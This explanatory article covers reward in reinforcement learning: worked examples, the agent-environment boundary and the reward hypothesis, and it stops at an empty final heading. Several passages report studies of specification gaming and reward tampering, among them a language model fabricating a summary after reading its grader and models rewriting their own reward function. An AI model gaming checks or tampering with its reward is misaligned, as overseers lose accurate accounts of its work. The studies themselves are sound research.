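# Reward in Reinforcement Learning: Convention or Measurable Fact, and Can Agents Pursue the Rewards People Define?

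## What is reward in reinforcement learning, and what is in dispute about it?

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error in which a single number, the reward, marks how good or bad each outcome is. The term covers both a branch of computer science that builds such learners and a body of theory in psychology and neuroscience that describes animals and people as such learners. It grew out of the conditioning experiments of Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner, who used food, without instructions, to teach cats to open boxes and pigeons to play games. Engineers now use it to train robots, game-playing programs, and the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

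Textbooks describe the learner, or agent, as maximising reward. This leaves open whether reward is a measurable fact or only a modeller's way of describing what happens, and whether people who define a reward can get an agent to pursue it. People who argue about either question often mean different things by "reward", so this section starts with the basic framework.

### The loop, with numbers

In the standard model, an agent and an environment take turns. At each time step, the environment is in some state. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. If the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, the model is a Markov decision process.

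*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a small grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. In a simplified version that lasts five steps, one diamond is two pushes away from the goal area and one rock is a single push away. The state is the position of everything on the grid, and the actions are moves. An agent that pushes the diamond into the goal area collects 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, because the diamond counts again at every step it stays there. An agent that pushes the rock in collects −1 at each of the five steps.

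The quantity that the theory tells the agent to maximise is the return, a sum in which later rewards usually count for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the diamond plan has a return of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656, or about 3.095. The rock plan has a return of about −4.095.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance. A policy of choosing between the two plans by coin toss has an expected return of −0.5. This expected return is the value of the starting state under that policy, and a value function gives the value of every state under a policy.

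Value and reward are easy to confuse. After the first push, the diamond is still outside the goal area and the reward is 0, but an agent that will push again next turn is in a state worth 3.439. Multiplying that by 0.9 gives 3.095 again, which is how learning algorithms pass information about later rewards to earlier states. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, uses coffee as an example. Drinking it may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but it has a high expected value because it leads to the drinking.

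One of the simplest learning rules keeps a numerical preference for each plan. The agent chooses each plan with probability proportional to e raised to its preference, so it chooses plans with higher preferences more often. After the agent tries a plan, the rule adds α(G − b)(1 − p) to that plan's preference, where G is the return, b the average return so far, p the probability with which the agent chose the plan, and α a small step size. With only two plans, the other plan's preference falls by the same amount. If the agent starts by choosing with a coin toss and tries the diamond plan, with α at 0.1 and b at −0.5, that plan's preference rises by 0.18 and the rock plan's falls by 0.18. The agent will then choose the diamond plan 59% of the time. Much of the training of today's language models uses more elaborate versions of this rule, with billions of parameters in place of two preferences.

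### One word for several things

What was "the reward" in that example? There are at least five candidates, and they form a causal chain.

1. What the designer wants, which is diamonds in the goal area.
2. The reward function as written: a line of code that subtracts the count of rocks from the count of diamonds.
3. The number that the grader computes on a given occasion. This depends on the code and also on what goes into it. If faulty camera software labels a shiny rock as a diamond, the code returns +1 where the designer's rule, correctly applied, gives −1.
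4. The number as stored, which is what reaches the learning algorithm. Suppose a fault shifts the decimal point, so that a return of 3.095 arrives as 30.95. The same update then lifts the diamond plan from 50% to 96%, although the code and the camera both worked perfectly.
5. The change to the agent's parameters, here +0.18 and −0.18. Once training stops, these changes are all that remains of the reward inside the agent. An engineer could delete the counting code and the agent would go on pushing diamonds.

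Everitt and colleagues mainly distinguish between intended rewards, which encourage the intended task, and observed rewards, which they define as the output of the reward process and the input to the agent. The ordinary formalism uses one symbol for both, on the assumption that the designer has chosen rewards so that collecting them amounts to doing the task. Everitt and colleagues set out to question that assumption.

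The chain can fail at its first link, when the written rule doesn't match what people want. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. The code ran as written and returned the correct number for that rule, so nothing after the first link failed.

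Language models do the same with tests and checklists. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a set of tasks, including one to summarise an article whose file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model that Anthropic released in early 2025, opened the scoring program, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary in the right format, which got a high score without any change to the program. Every frontier model in the study gamed its task at least sometimes in most of the eight settings.

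The score in that experiment was not used to update any model's parameters, so there was no learning, and links four and five were missing. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a forum post, distinguishes two things that people confuse here. A model can game an evaluation it knows about, such as a set of test cases, whether or not it was trained on that evaluation. Training can also exploit a badly chosen reward without the model gaming any tests, as when a model learns to flatter because its graders liked flattery. The two often occur together, and there is some evidence that they are linked. In four pairs of openly available models, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that the version trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed its tasks 32% to 170% more often than its predecessor.

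Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering as inappropriate influence by the agent on the reward process itself, and they explicitly exclude gaming. In their account, an agent may interfere with the reward function as it runs, for instance by rewriting its source code or output, or with the information the function receives about the world. Their example of the first kind starts from a real bug in some versions of Super Mario, which lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set the score directly. Tampering is possible because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, any specification exists somewhere physically, in a computer's memory or a person's head, and an agent that acts in the real world may be able to reach it.

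*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. The models then rewrote their own reward function in less than 1% of trials, though they had not been trained to do so. According to the review, such a curriculum may not arise naturally.

Gaming and tampering are hard to tell apart when an agent affects the grader's inputs. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which made a human evaluator think it had grasped the object. They classify this as specification gaming. But *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, another forum post, defines input tampering as giving the reward function the same inputs it would receive from a desirable world,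 and the hovering hand seems to fit that definition too. The classification depends on whether the camera angle counts as part of the task or part of the scoring apparatus. Usage also differs between papers. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats manipulation of the measurement (often called wireheading) as a subset of reward hacking, but still distinguishes it from ordinary hacking for practical purposes, since a better-written reward would fix ordinary hacking but would not stop an agent that can reach the measuring process.

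### Constructs and quantities

Psychologists in the 1940s were similarly confused about terms like "drive" and "habit strength", which appeared in equations about rats but had never been observed. *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables* (MacCorquodale and Meehl, 1948) proposed sorting such terms into two classes.

An intervening variable only summarises measured relations. For example, to give the resistance of a wire is to say only that so many volts will produce so many amperes. The definition of such a variable uses no words beyond those of the measurements, and its value comes from grouping terms in the measured law. Statements about the variable can be false only if the law is false.

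A hypothetical construct posits something unobserved, such as the electron or the small colliding particles in the kinetic theory of gases. A physicist can derive the law that pressure times volume is constant at a given temperature by assuming these particles exist, but the law could hold even if they did not. MacCorquodale and Meehl therefore describe such terms as having "surplus meaning", a phrase they take from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

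A word can move from one class to the other when its meaning changes. In the psychologist Clark Hull's theory, habit strength was a product of four functions of things an experimenter controls, such as the number of reinforcements and the delay before each. If that is all the term means, habit strength exists "in the trivial sense that the law holds". If it also means some condition of the rat's nervous system, the theory can be wrong even if every equation fits. MacCorquodale and Meehl thought psychoanalysts had changed the meaning of libido in this way without saying so, from a name for a set of needs to a fluid that flows and gets dammed up.

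On their account, an intervening variable is partly a matter of convention. One could regroup Hull's equation into 15 equivalent sets of variables, and only convenience would favour one set over another. But some terms can be measured in more than one way. An experimenter can measure an electric current by the silver it deposits or by how far it deflects a needle, and the agreement between the two measurements is a fact about the world that no definition guarantees.

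Reward can be an empirical quantity, an intervening variable or a hypothetical construct. An engineer who reads a 1 from the grid program's log has an empirical quantity and needs to infer nothing beyond the log's accuracy. An observer without the log, who sees the agent push diamonds and leave rocks alone, might write "diamonds +1, rocks −1" as shorthand for those moves, which makes reward an intervening variable. If the observer adds that something inside the agent registers diamonds as good and causes the pushing, the +1 becomes a hypothetical construct. That claim could be false even if the agent's behaviour were exactly the same. Haas reports the same split over value in the study of human choice, where neoclassical economists mostly treat value as a theoretical construct, with people choosing as if they maximised it, while neuroeconomists hold that the brain actually assigns values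 to the options.

### The two disputes

People disagree about which parts of the reward process are measurable facts and which are a modeller's interpretation. In a computer, an engineer can read the code, print the grader's output and compare the parameters before and after an update, but it is disputed whether any of these is the reward that the theory describes. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) defined intelligence using a reward signal that the environment sends to the agent. They conceded that, strictly speaking, "reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment", and that the most accurate framework would have a separate goal system to interpret that state. Animals pose a different difficulty, because nobody wrote a reward function for them and there is no log to read.

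What a designer wants is hard to measure, even in a machine. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes text-based grid worlds with two scores, an observed reward and a hidden one that represents a safety objective. Frontier models earned high observed reward while failing on the hidden objective. In a test of whether models would accept interruption, some got a good hidden score only because they had misunderstood the environment. The experimenters could measure the gap between the two scores because they had written both functions, so the hidden score was itself a written rule standing in for what they wanted. Whether some reward could stand in for every goal is the subject of the reward hypothesis, which *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts among the field's dogmas.

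Researchers disagree about whether people can build an agent that pursues the reward they define. In a weak sense, an agent pursues reward if its policy collects a lot of it. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* uses a stronger sense, calling an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers reward without the task done to the task done without reward. The essay argues that the usual training methods don't automatically produce such agents. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that an idealised advanced agent could come to treat the sending of the reward as what satisfied people, since no observation could refute this, and would then have a reason to take over the sending. A designer who wanted diamonds, for example, would consider this a failure, even though the agent would be pursuing reward in the strictest sense.

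In the grid world, we cannot tell from a training log which of these possibilities is true. Suppose we add a button that writes 100 into the reward record and replace one of the diamonds with cut glass, which the program does not count. One trained agent might walk to the button. Another might ignore it and push only real diamonds. A third might push the glass as readily as the diamonds, because it learned to push anything that glitters. All three agents make the same moves before the button and the glass are added, so their training logs are identical.

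## Who or what supplies the reward: the environment, the agent or the designer?

In the grid world, a line of code counted diamonds and rocks and passed the result to the learning algorithm. Textbook writers and their critics disagree about whether that line belongs to the environment or to the agent, partly because "agent" sometimes means the learning algorithm and sometimes the whole robot or animal.

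In the field's standard textbook, reward comes from the environment. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and sensors and an animal's muscles and skeleton. Sutton and Barto accept that robots and animals presumably compute their rewards inside their own bodies, but they place this computation outside the agent because it defines the agent's task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

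Barto also co-wrote *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), which calls the usual diagram seriously misleading when applied to animals. That diagram places the "critic", the component that scores behaviour, in the outside world. Singh, Lewis and Barto instead draw an organism that contains both a learning agent and an internal environment, where a critic turns sensations into rewards. They conclude that all rewards are internal. The rewards are internal to the organism, but the critic is still outside the box labelled "agent", as in the textbook.

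### One robot, described twice

Sutton and Barto's example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office shows that it makes little difference whether we say the environment, the agent or the designer supplies the reward. The robot's battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. The reward is +1 for each can and −3 for a flat battery, because somebody has to rescue the robot. Suppose that a successful search collects two cans and a wait collects one, that half of all searches on a high battery leave it low, and that half of all searches on a low battery run it flat.

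In one description, the office sends the robot its new battery level and a number, such as +2 or −3, after each action. In the other, the office sends only sensor readings, and a critic program inside the robot turns "two cans" into +2 and "battery flat" into −3.

Suppose the robot learns by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state. After every step, the estimate for the action taken moves a fraction of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. In this example, the fraction is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and all the estimates start at 0. The robot searches on a high battery, finds two cans and ends up on a low battery, so its estimate for searching on a high battery becomes 0.1 × 2, or 0.2. It searches again and runs flat, and somebody rescues and recharges it. Its estimate for searching on a low battery becomes 0.1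 × (−3 + 0.9 × 0.2), or −0.282.

Both descriptions give these numbers because the learning rule receives +2 and then −3 in each. With enough exploration and a gradually shrinking fraction, both robots learn to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. This policy has a value of about 13.8 starting from a high battery. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) make the same point in general terms in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*. They define a reward function over the history of actions and observations, and note that their framework is unaffected by whether the reward is a function inside the agent or a number that arrives with each observation.

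Moving the boundary can change other quantities. If the robot's battery gauge belongs to the environment, the agent's states are "high" and "low", but if the gauge is part of the agent, the environment's state is the exact charge, and the best possible policy might treat 5% differently from 25%. "The optimal value function" then refers to something else, even though the robot is the same. In an exercise, Sutton and Barto note that a driver's actions could be pedal presses, tyre torques, muscle twitches or choices of destination, and ask whether the boundary is a free choice. They say elsewhere in the text that different purposes can call for different boundaries.

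### What the choice leaves alone

How the reward is computed is a separate question from where anyone draws the boundary between agent and environment. Suppose a can-collecting robot counts cans by weighing its bin. A brick in the bin would then earn a reward. If the robot used a camera instead, the brick would earn nothing, but a convincing picture of a can might. These two ways of computing reward could train very different robots, whether an engineer called the computation part of the robot or part of its environment.

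Whether the number affected learning is also a fact. In the robot, the +2 changed one estimate by 0.2. If the can counter only drove a display in the lobby, and no learning algorithm used its output, the +2 would not be a reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, Hadi Vafaii's account of a 2026 talk, reports Abel's view that reward takes on meaning only once it enters an optimisation process.

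Neither fact explains why the robot has that particular critic. The obvious source of a critic is evolution for an animal and an engineer for a machine.

### Searching for a reward function

Singh and colleagues studied the evolutionary case by separating reward from fitness, the score by which they compared whole lifetimes. For a given kind of learner and a given set of environments, they define the optimal reward function r* as

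r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the full history of an agent that learns only from r in a randomly drawn environment, F is the fitness function, and E is the average over environments and chance.

In both of their experiments, barriers with gaps in them divided a 6-by-6 grid into four rooms. In the first experiment, food was always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners differed from one environment to the next. Eating relieved the agent's hunger for one time step, and each step without hunger added one to its fitness. Drinking did not directly increase fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After drinking, the agent had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

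A reward function in this experiment assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such functions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and scored each one at its best settings for learning rate and exploration, so careless tuning is an unlikely explanation for a poor result. This function came out on top:

| Agent's condition | Best reward found |
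|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

The first two rows differ by a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty while hungry, although the fitness function doesn't include thirst. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included some such penalty. The benefit was greatest at 0.04 and shrank with smaller or larger penalties. Some functions made it so rewarding not to be thirsty that the agents drank and didn't eat often enough. The last two rows mean little, though they seem to favour thirst, because the agents were hungry so much of the time that Singh and colleagues left the cases where they weren't out of the analysis.

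The simpler kind of fitness-based function gave a positive reward when the agent was not hungry and zero when it was, and the best of these did very badly. The other kind could assign any two values to those states. It did better, perhaps because a small negative reward for being hungry pushes a new agent to try actions it has not tried.

Rewarding something other than fitness can produce more fitness when agents have limited time to learn. Q-learning eventually finds the best policy for whatever reward it receives, so an agent with unlimited time could learn that water leads to food. These agents had a finite life, and the thirst penalty gave them a reason to drink from the start. Each agent still had to learn where the water was, because its location varied between environments.

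The second experiment placed two boxes in randomly chosen corners. A closed box contained food, which escaped one time step after the agent opened the box. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. In one version, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and food appeared only in the second half, so nothing the agent did in the first half could raise its fitness.

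Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions here. The best one for the delayed version gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, so a half-open box reduced the penalty even when it was empty. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes during the foodless first half of their lives, and ate at close to their full rate as soon as food appeared at step 10,000. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning then. An observer who saw only the first half might well have called the box-opening play or curiosity.

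The results show that the best reward depends on the learner and its lifespan as well as on the world, so knowing what helps an organism reproduce isn't enough to determine it. They don't show that real animals have rewards of this form, which would require evidence from animals. Singh and colleagues also wrote the fitness function and chose which features a reward could depend on. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) removes the need for a fitness function written by people. Its agents inherit reward functions from their parents, with mutations, and die of hunger or old age, so no central program ranks them, although people still wrote the rules of the simulated world.

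### People at the end of the chain

Mathewson (2024), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *The Reward Problem* that rewards throughout reinforcement learning come from people, and knows of no environment where they do not. Researchers usually take a reward signal as given and study how to maximise it efficiently. Mathewson's "reward problem" is the question of where that signal should come from, and how anyone could supply one for each new task in the real world.

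The simplest of Mathewson's cases is Cart Pole, a classic exercise in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. Someone decided that keeping the pole up longer was better and coded that preference into the environment, and any agent that trains there receives the resulting reward.

Even Go, which already has winners, required such a decision. The program that mastered the game received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step. Human rule sets disagree in rare cases about who has won, so the programmers had to adopt a version of the rules that gives a computable score for every game.

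For the video game Dota, OpenAI's researchers built the reward from several game signals, using weights that experts on the game chose and the team later adjusted a few times. When they rewarded only winning and losing, training was about ten times slower and stalled for a while partway through. The combined reward looks much like the thirst penalty, with people doing the search by judgement and trial. It also goes against Sutton and Barto's advice to reward a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them and lose the game.

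Sony's team had a similar problem with the racing game Gran Turismo. They rewarded the agent for progress around the track and penalised it for collisions and leaving the course. The agent learned to stay behind fast opponents, because following them earned plenty of progress without the risk of a crash. The team disliked this behaviour and added a reward for overtaking, so the final reward function came from the designers' reaction to what the agent did.

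People are still involved when a program learns the reward function, because they supply the data instead of writing the formula. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program infers a reward function from expert demonstrations. Other methods train a reward model on people's comparisons of behaviour. Mathewson also considers letting reward functions evolve, but argues that somebody would still have to judge whether the resulting behaviour was intelligent or interesting.

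That last step uses "comes from" rather loosely. A person who judges the finished behaviour may not have supplied the reward that trained it, and no person picked which reward functions survived in the birth-and-death simulation. All four of Mathewson's cases fit the narrower claim that people have written or taught the rewards in the field's well-known environments.

Another reason Mathewson gives for keeping reward in the environment is that a single external reward lets researchers compare agents fairly. If each agent computed its own reward, a high score might only mean that its reward function was lenient. This is a good reason to use a common measure, but that measure need not be the reward. Singh and colleagues used one fitness function to compare agents across thousands of different reward functions. A researcher could likewise train two can-collecting robots on different rewards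 and then compare how many cans each collects.

### Should the environment send the reward at all?

Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, and Vafaii have both criticised the formalism for having the environment send the reward. The essay *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* agrees with them and bases its argument on perception. No animal has direct access to the world, so its brain infers what is out there from electrical signals. Photons exist, for example, but the brain constructs colour. An animal must likewise infer its rewards by observing how the world has changed, so the reward mechanism belongs in the agent.

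Sutton and Barto's text already contains a reply to this objection. They grant that the computation happens inside the body, but call it external because they define the agent as something smaller than the body. If Goldberg's "agent" is the whole animal and theirs is the part that learns to choose, both can be right about where the critic is. The objection does correct the impression that rewards exist in the environment ready to be received, like light or heat. For example, an office contains cans, but some further process has to score them.

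The essay also rejects the common remedy of giving agents "intrinsic" rewards for surprise or prediction error. People have studied the night sky for millennia, though it is among the most predictable things they see. An agent that sought surprise would soon lose interest in it. This is a good argument against explaining scientific curiosity as a search for surprise. But it doesn't help decide where the boundary between agent and environment lies, because a reward for surprise would fail in the same way if it came from the environment.

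Putting the critic inside an animal also leaves open what the critic computes. In a debate that Sensorimotor AI (2026) summarised, the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh complained that a reward function whose only known property is "more when behavior is better" gives experimenters nothing to measure. He wanted quantities with physical units, such as the net energy a foraging animal gains per unit of time. Adam Lowet, who defended reinforcement learning, answered that engineers have built working systems by constructing value functions, and that value functions help explain learning as well as choice. His answer is strongest for machines, because someone has built the quantity and can identify it. Whether brains contain anything similar has to be tested empirically.

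Whether the critic counts as part of the agent or the environment is therefore a convention, and so is the phrase "the environment sends the reward". What the critic computes, who or what gave it that form, and which parameters its output changes are matters of fact. People can confuse this convention with the facts when they talk about moving reward into the agent. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) make no assumption about the source of reward in their definitions, yet they propose that an agent operating phone apps should check outcomes instead of the environment. They plan to replace outside judges with learned ones, step by step. Replacing the judges changes the computation, so the trained agent could turn out differently.

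The convention also depends on what the agent can control. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the line between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control over its surroundings. Suppose the can-collecting robot learns to edit its own critic and can enter any number it likes. By Sutton and Barto's rule, the critic is then no longer part of the environment, and the robot's task is no longer beyond its power to change.

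## Can every goal be expressed as a reward?

Even if the can-collecting robot cannot touch its critic and its designer can write any reward function, some goals might have no reward function that fits them. Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed in 2004 that every goal has one. Under his reward hypothesis, any goal "can be well thought of" as an attempt to maximize the expected total of an agent's rewards, where each reward is a single number.

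The hypothesis covers more than games and robots. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, reports a 2023 discussion in which Sutton and Haas applied it to moral judgement and distinguished reward from pleasure. An athlete may train through pain for a later achievement, so pursuing a painful goal does not contradict the hypothesis.

"Well thought of" is vague, so anyone who wants to test the hypothesis has to decide what a goal is and when a reward function expresses it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who responds only to reward. Alice already has preferences about what Bob does and uses reward to convey them. The question is whether reward can express everything she might want.

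That depends on how much she wants to convey. If she wants one policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, she can give Bob a reward of 1 for each action that matches it and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that the question becomes rather trivial on this reading. But people who set a task usually accept several ways of doing it and consider some failures worse than others. Abel and colleagues therefore study richer kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible sequences of states and actions.

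Abel and colleagues consider only Markov rewards, which depend on the current step and not on earlier ones. A reward function captures a set of acceptable policies if every acceptable policy has a higher value from the starting state than every unacceptable one. In their main version, the acceptable policies must also have equal value. They proved that for each kind of task, at least one environment has a task of that kind that no Markov reward captures.

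### A two-tone siren

Their simplest counterexample has two states and two actions, and can be pictured as a siren. The states are odd and even steps, which alternate whatever the siren does, and the actions are playing a high tone and playing a low tone. The designer wants a two-tone sound and doesn't mind which tone comes first. So "high on odd, low on even" and "low on odd, high on even" are both acceptable, but a constant high or low tone is not.

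A Markov reward function for the siren consists of four numbers. Let *a* and *b* be the rewards for a high and a low tone on odd steps, and *c* and *d* the rewards for a high and a low tone on even steps. The siren starts on an odd step and γ is 0.9, so the odd steps have a total weight of 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + …, or about 5.26, and the even steps have 0.9 times that, or about 4.74.

| Policy (odd, even) | Acceptable? | Value | Value if a = d = 1 and b = c = 0 |
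|---|---|---|---|
| High, low | Yes | 5.26a + 4.74d | 10 |
| Low, high | Yes | 5.26b + 4.74c | 0 |
| High, high | No | 5.26a + 4.74c | 5.26 |
| Low, low | No | 5.26b + 4.74d | 4.74 |

The two acceptable policies have a total value of 5.26(a + b) + 4.74(c + d), and so do the two unacceptable ones. No choice of the four numbers can make both acceptable policies strictly better than both unacceptable ones, because their total would then be larger. If the designer makes the two acceptable policies tie for the best value, the two unacceptable ones, the constant tones, must tie with them.

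Changing the discount factor doesn't help, and Abel and colleagues note that changing how actions lead from one state to another doesn't either. Their proofs give a more general reason. Under any reward function, an agent can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without the policy's value ever falling. If every acceptable policy has a higher value than every unacceptable one, a series of such changes that starts with an acceptable policy passes only through acceptable policies. It must therefore be possible to get from any acceptable policy to any other by single changes without leaving the acceptable set. The two good siren policies differ in both states, and changing the action in just one state turns either of them into a constant tone. "Always move in the same direction" can't be expressed as a reward in a grid world for the same reason,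 because the four policies that satisfy it differ in every square.

The rewards in the last column are enough for an engineer who just needs a siren, provided the learner finds the optimal policy, "high, low". But "low, high" is an equally good siren, and its value is 0, below both constant tones. A learner that had settled on it would get more reward by switching to a constant tone. Skalse and Abate argue that such errors matter in practice, because learning in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank the suboptimal ones correctly.

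Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that either find a suitable reward function or determine that none exists. The algorithm for acceptable policies first computes how often each policy will take each action in each state, giving later visits less weight, as with the 5.26 and 4.74 above. A policy's value is the sum of the unknown rewards, each multiplied by its weighted count, so "this policy beats that one" is a linear inequality. Linear programming can then find rewards that satisfy a list of these inequalities or show that they conflict. The list only needs to compare acceptable policies with unacceptable ones that differ from them in a single state, so the running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. This method requires that rewards can take any value. If they must come from a fixed, finite set of numbers, the problem becomes NP-hard, and nobody knows an efficient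 general method.

Abel and colleagues used this algorithm to test random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets, so the siren example is not a rare exception. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But people don't choose their goals at random, so we can't infer from the experiment how often a real designer would run into the problem.

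### Adding memory

The siren is easy to express as a reward if the reward can depend on the past. The reward can be 1 whenever the tone differs from the one before, and 0 otherwise. Both two-tone policies then get 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step, which gives them a value of 9. The constant tones get nothing. The earlier argument about sums no longer applies, because the reward for a high tone on an even step now depends on the previous tone.

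The designer could get the same result by including the previous tone in the state. The reward would then be Markov again, in an environment with more states. Whether this goal has a Markov reward therefore depends partly on how the designer defines the state.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give a general version of this repair. Suppose the designer can assign a utility u to every possible history, so that a higher expected utility always means a better prospect. The reward for a new step can then be the amount by which that step changes the utility:

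reward = u(history including the new step) − u(history before it)

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. But the grader may have to store everything that has happened so far. Abel and colleagues left such rewards out partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that learning from them may be unrealistic.

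### The five axioms

Bowling and colleagues asked exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference between prospects, where a prospect is a probability distribution over finite histories of observations and actions. Four of their five conditions for a goal to be expressible come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice between gambles.

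1. Completeness: of any two prospects, the holder of the goal prefers one or is indifferent between them. Having no view at all is not allowed.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers "apple on heads, chocolate on tails" to "banana on heads, chocolate on tails", however the coin is weighted.
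4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience in front of two prospects multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that experience.

The fifth axiom is new. Bowling and colleagues use gambles in it to compare strengths of preference without assuming numbers from the start. Suppose the experience is an hour's wait, the prospects are a concert and a lecture, and γ is 1. The axiom then requires that a fair coin toss between "wait, then concert" and "lecture" is as good as one between "wait, then lecture" and "concert". The chance of having to wait is the same in both, and it must not matter which event the wait delays. For smaller values of γ, the coin is weighted.

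The first four axioms guarantee that a utility u exists. Set the utility of an empty history to 0, and let the reward r(t) be the utility of the experience t on its own. Applying the fifth axiom to some history h and the empty history then gives

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

This is the usual rule for the return, which the diamond example used to turn a later value of 3.439 into 0 + 0.9 × 3.439. The siren breaks the fifth axiom because its designer prefers a low tone after a high one and a high tone after a low one. A factor between 0 and 1 can weaken or erase a preference, but it can't reverse one.

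The theorem holds in both directions, so a goal has a Markov reward if and only if it satisfies all five axioms. When it does, an efficient algorithm from Bowling and colleagues can construct the reward. Critics of the hypothesis need to find only one reasonable goal that breaks an axiom. The theorem applies even to designers who have never heard of the axioms because, as Abel and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper on the field's dogmas, anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five. Bowling and colleagues have published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so only the assumptions remain open to dispute. One assumption is that a goal is a preference between histories. Another is that the discount may vary from one experience to the next, which gives the designer more freedom than the single fixed γ used in most reinforcement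 learning.

### What does a reward of 7 mean?

The axioms don't fix the size of the rewards, so doubling every reward in a function leaves the goal it expresses unchanged. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, conclude that a reward is a piece of syntax. A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. A reward function means the preference ordering it produces once the designer has also chosen how to combine rewards over time and across chance outcomes. Two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same ordering, much as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event.

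Abel and Ho's example of a change that preserves meaning is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning. Suppose a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours adds a daily bonus for beating the previous day's time. The best way to collect bonuses is to alternate slow and fast days. If the runner also subtracts an equal amount for getting slower, the gains and losses cancel over any such cycle, and the best training plan is the same as it was without the bonus.

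This reading partly answers whether reward is a convention. The scale of the numbers is a convention, but the ordering they represent is not, provided that somebody really has those preferences. Working out such an ordering from behaviour alone is a separate problem. Rewards with the same meaning can still affect a learner differently. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the ordering of policies unchanged but makes each update larger, much as the slipped decimal point did in the diamond example. Abel and Ho's account allows for this, since they expect representations with the same meaning to differ in how easily an agent can learn or compute with them.

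They also overstate the 2021 theorem by implying that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward captures. In an environment with a single state, the designer can capture any set of acceptable policies by giving a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest.

### Goals that break the axioms

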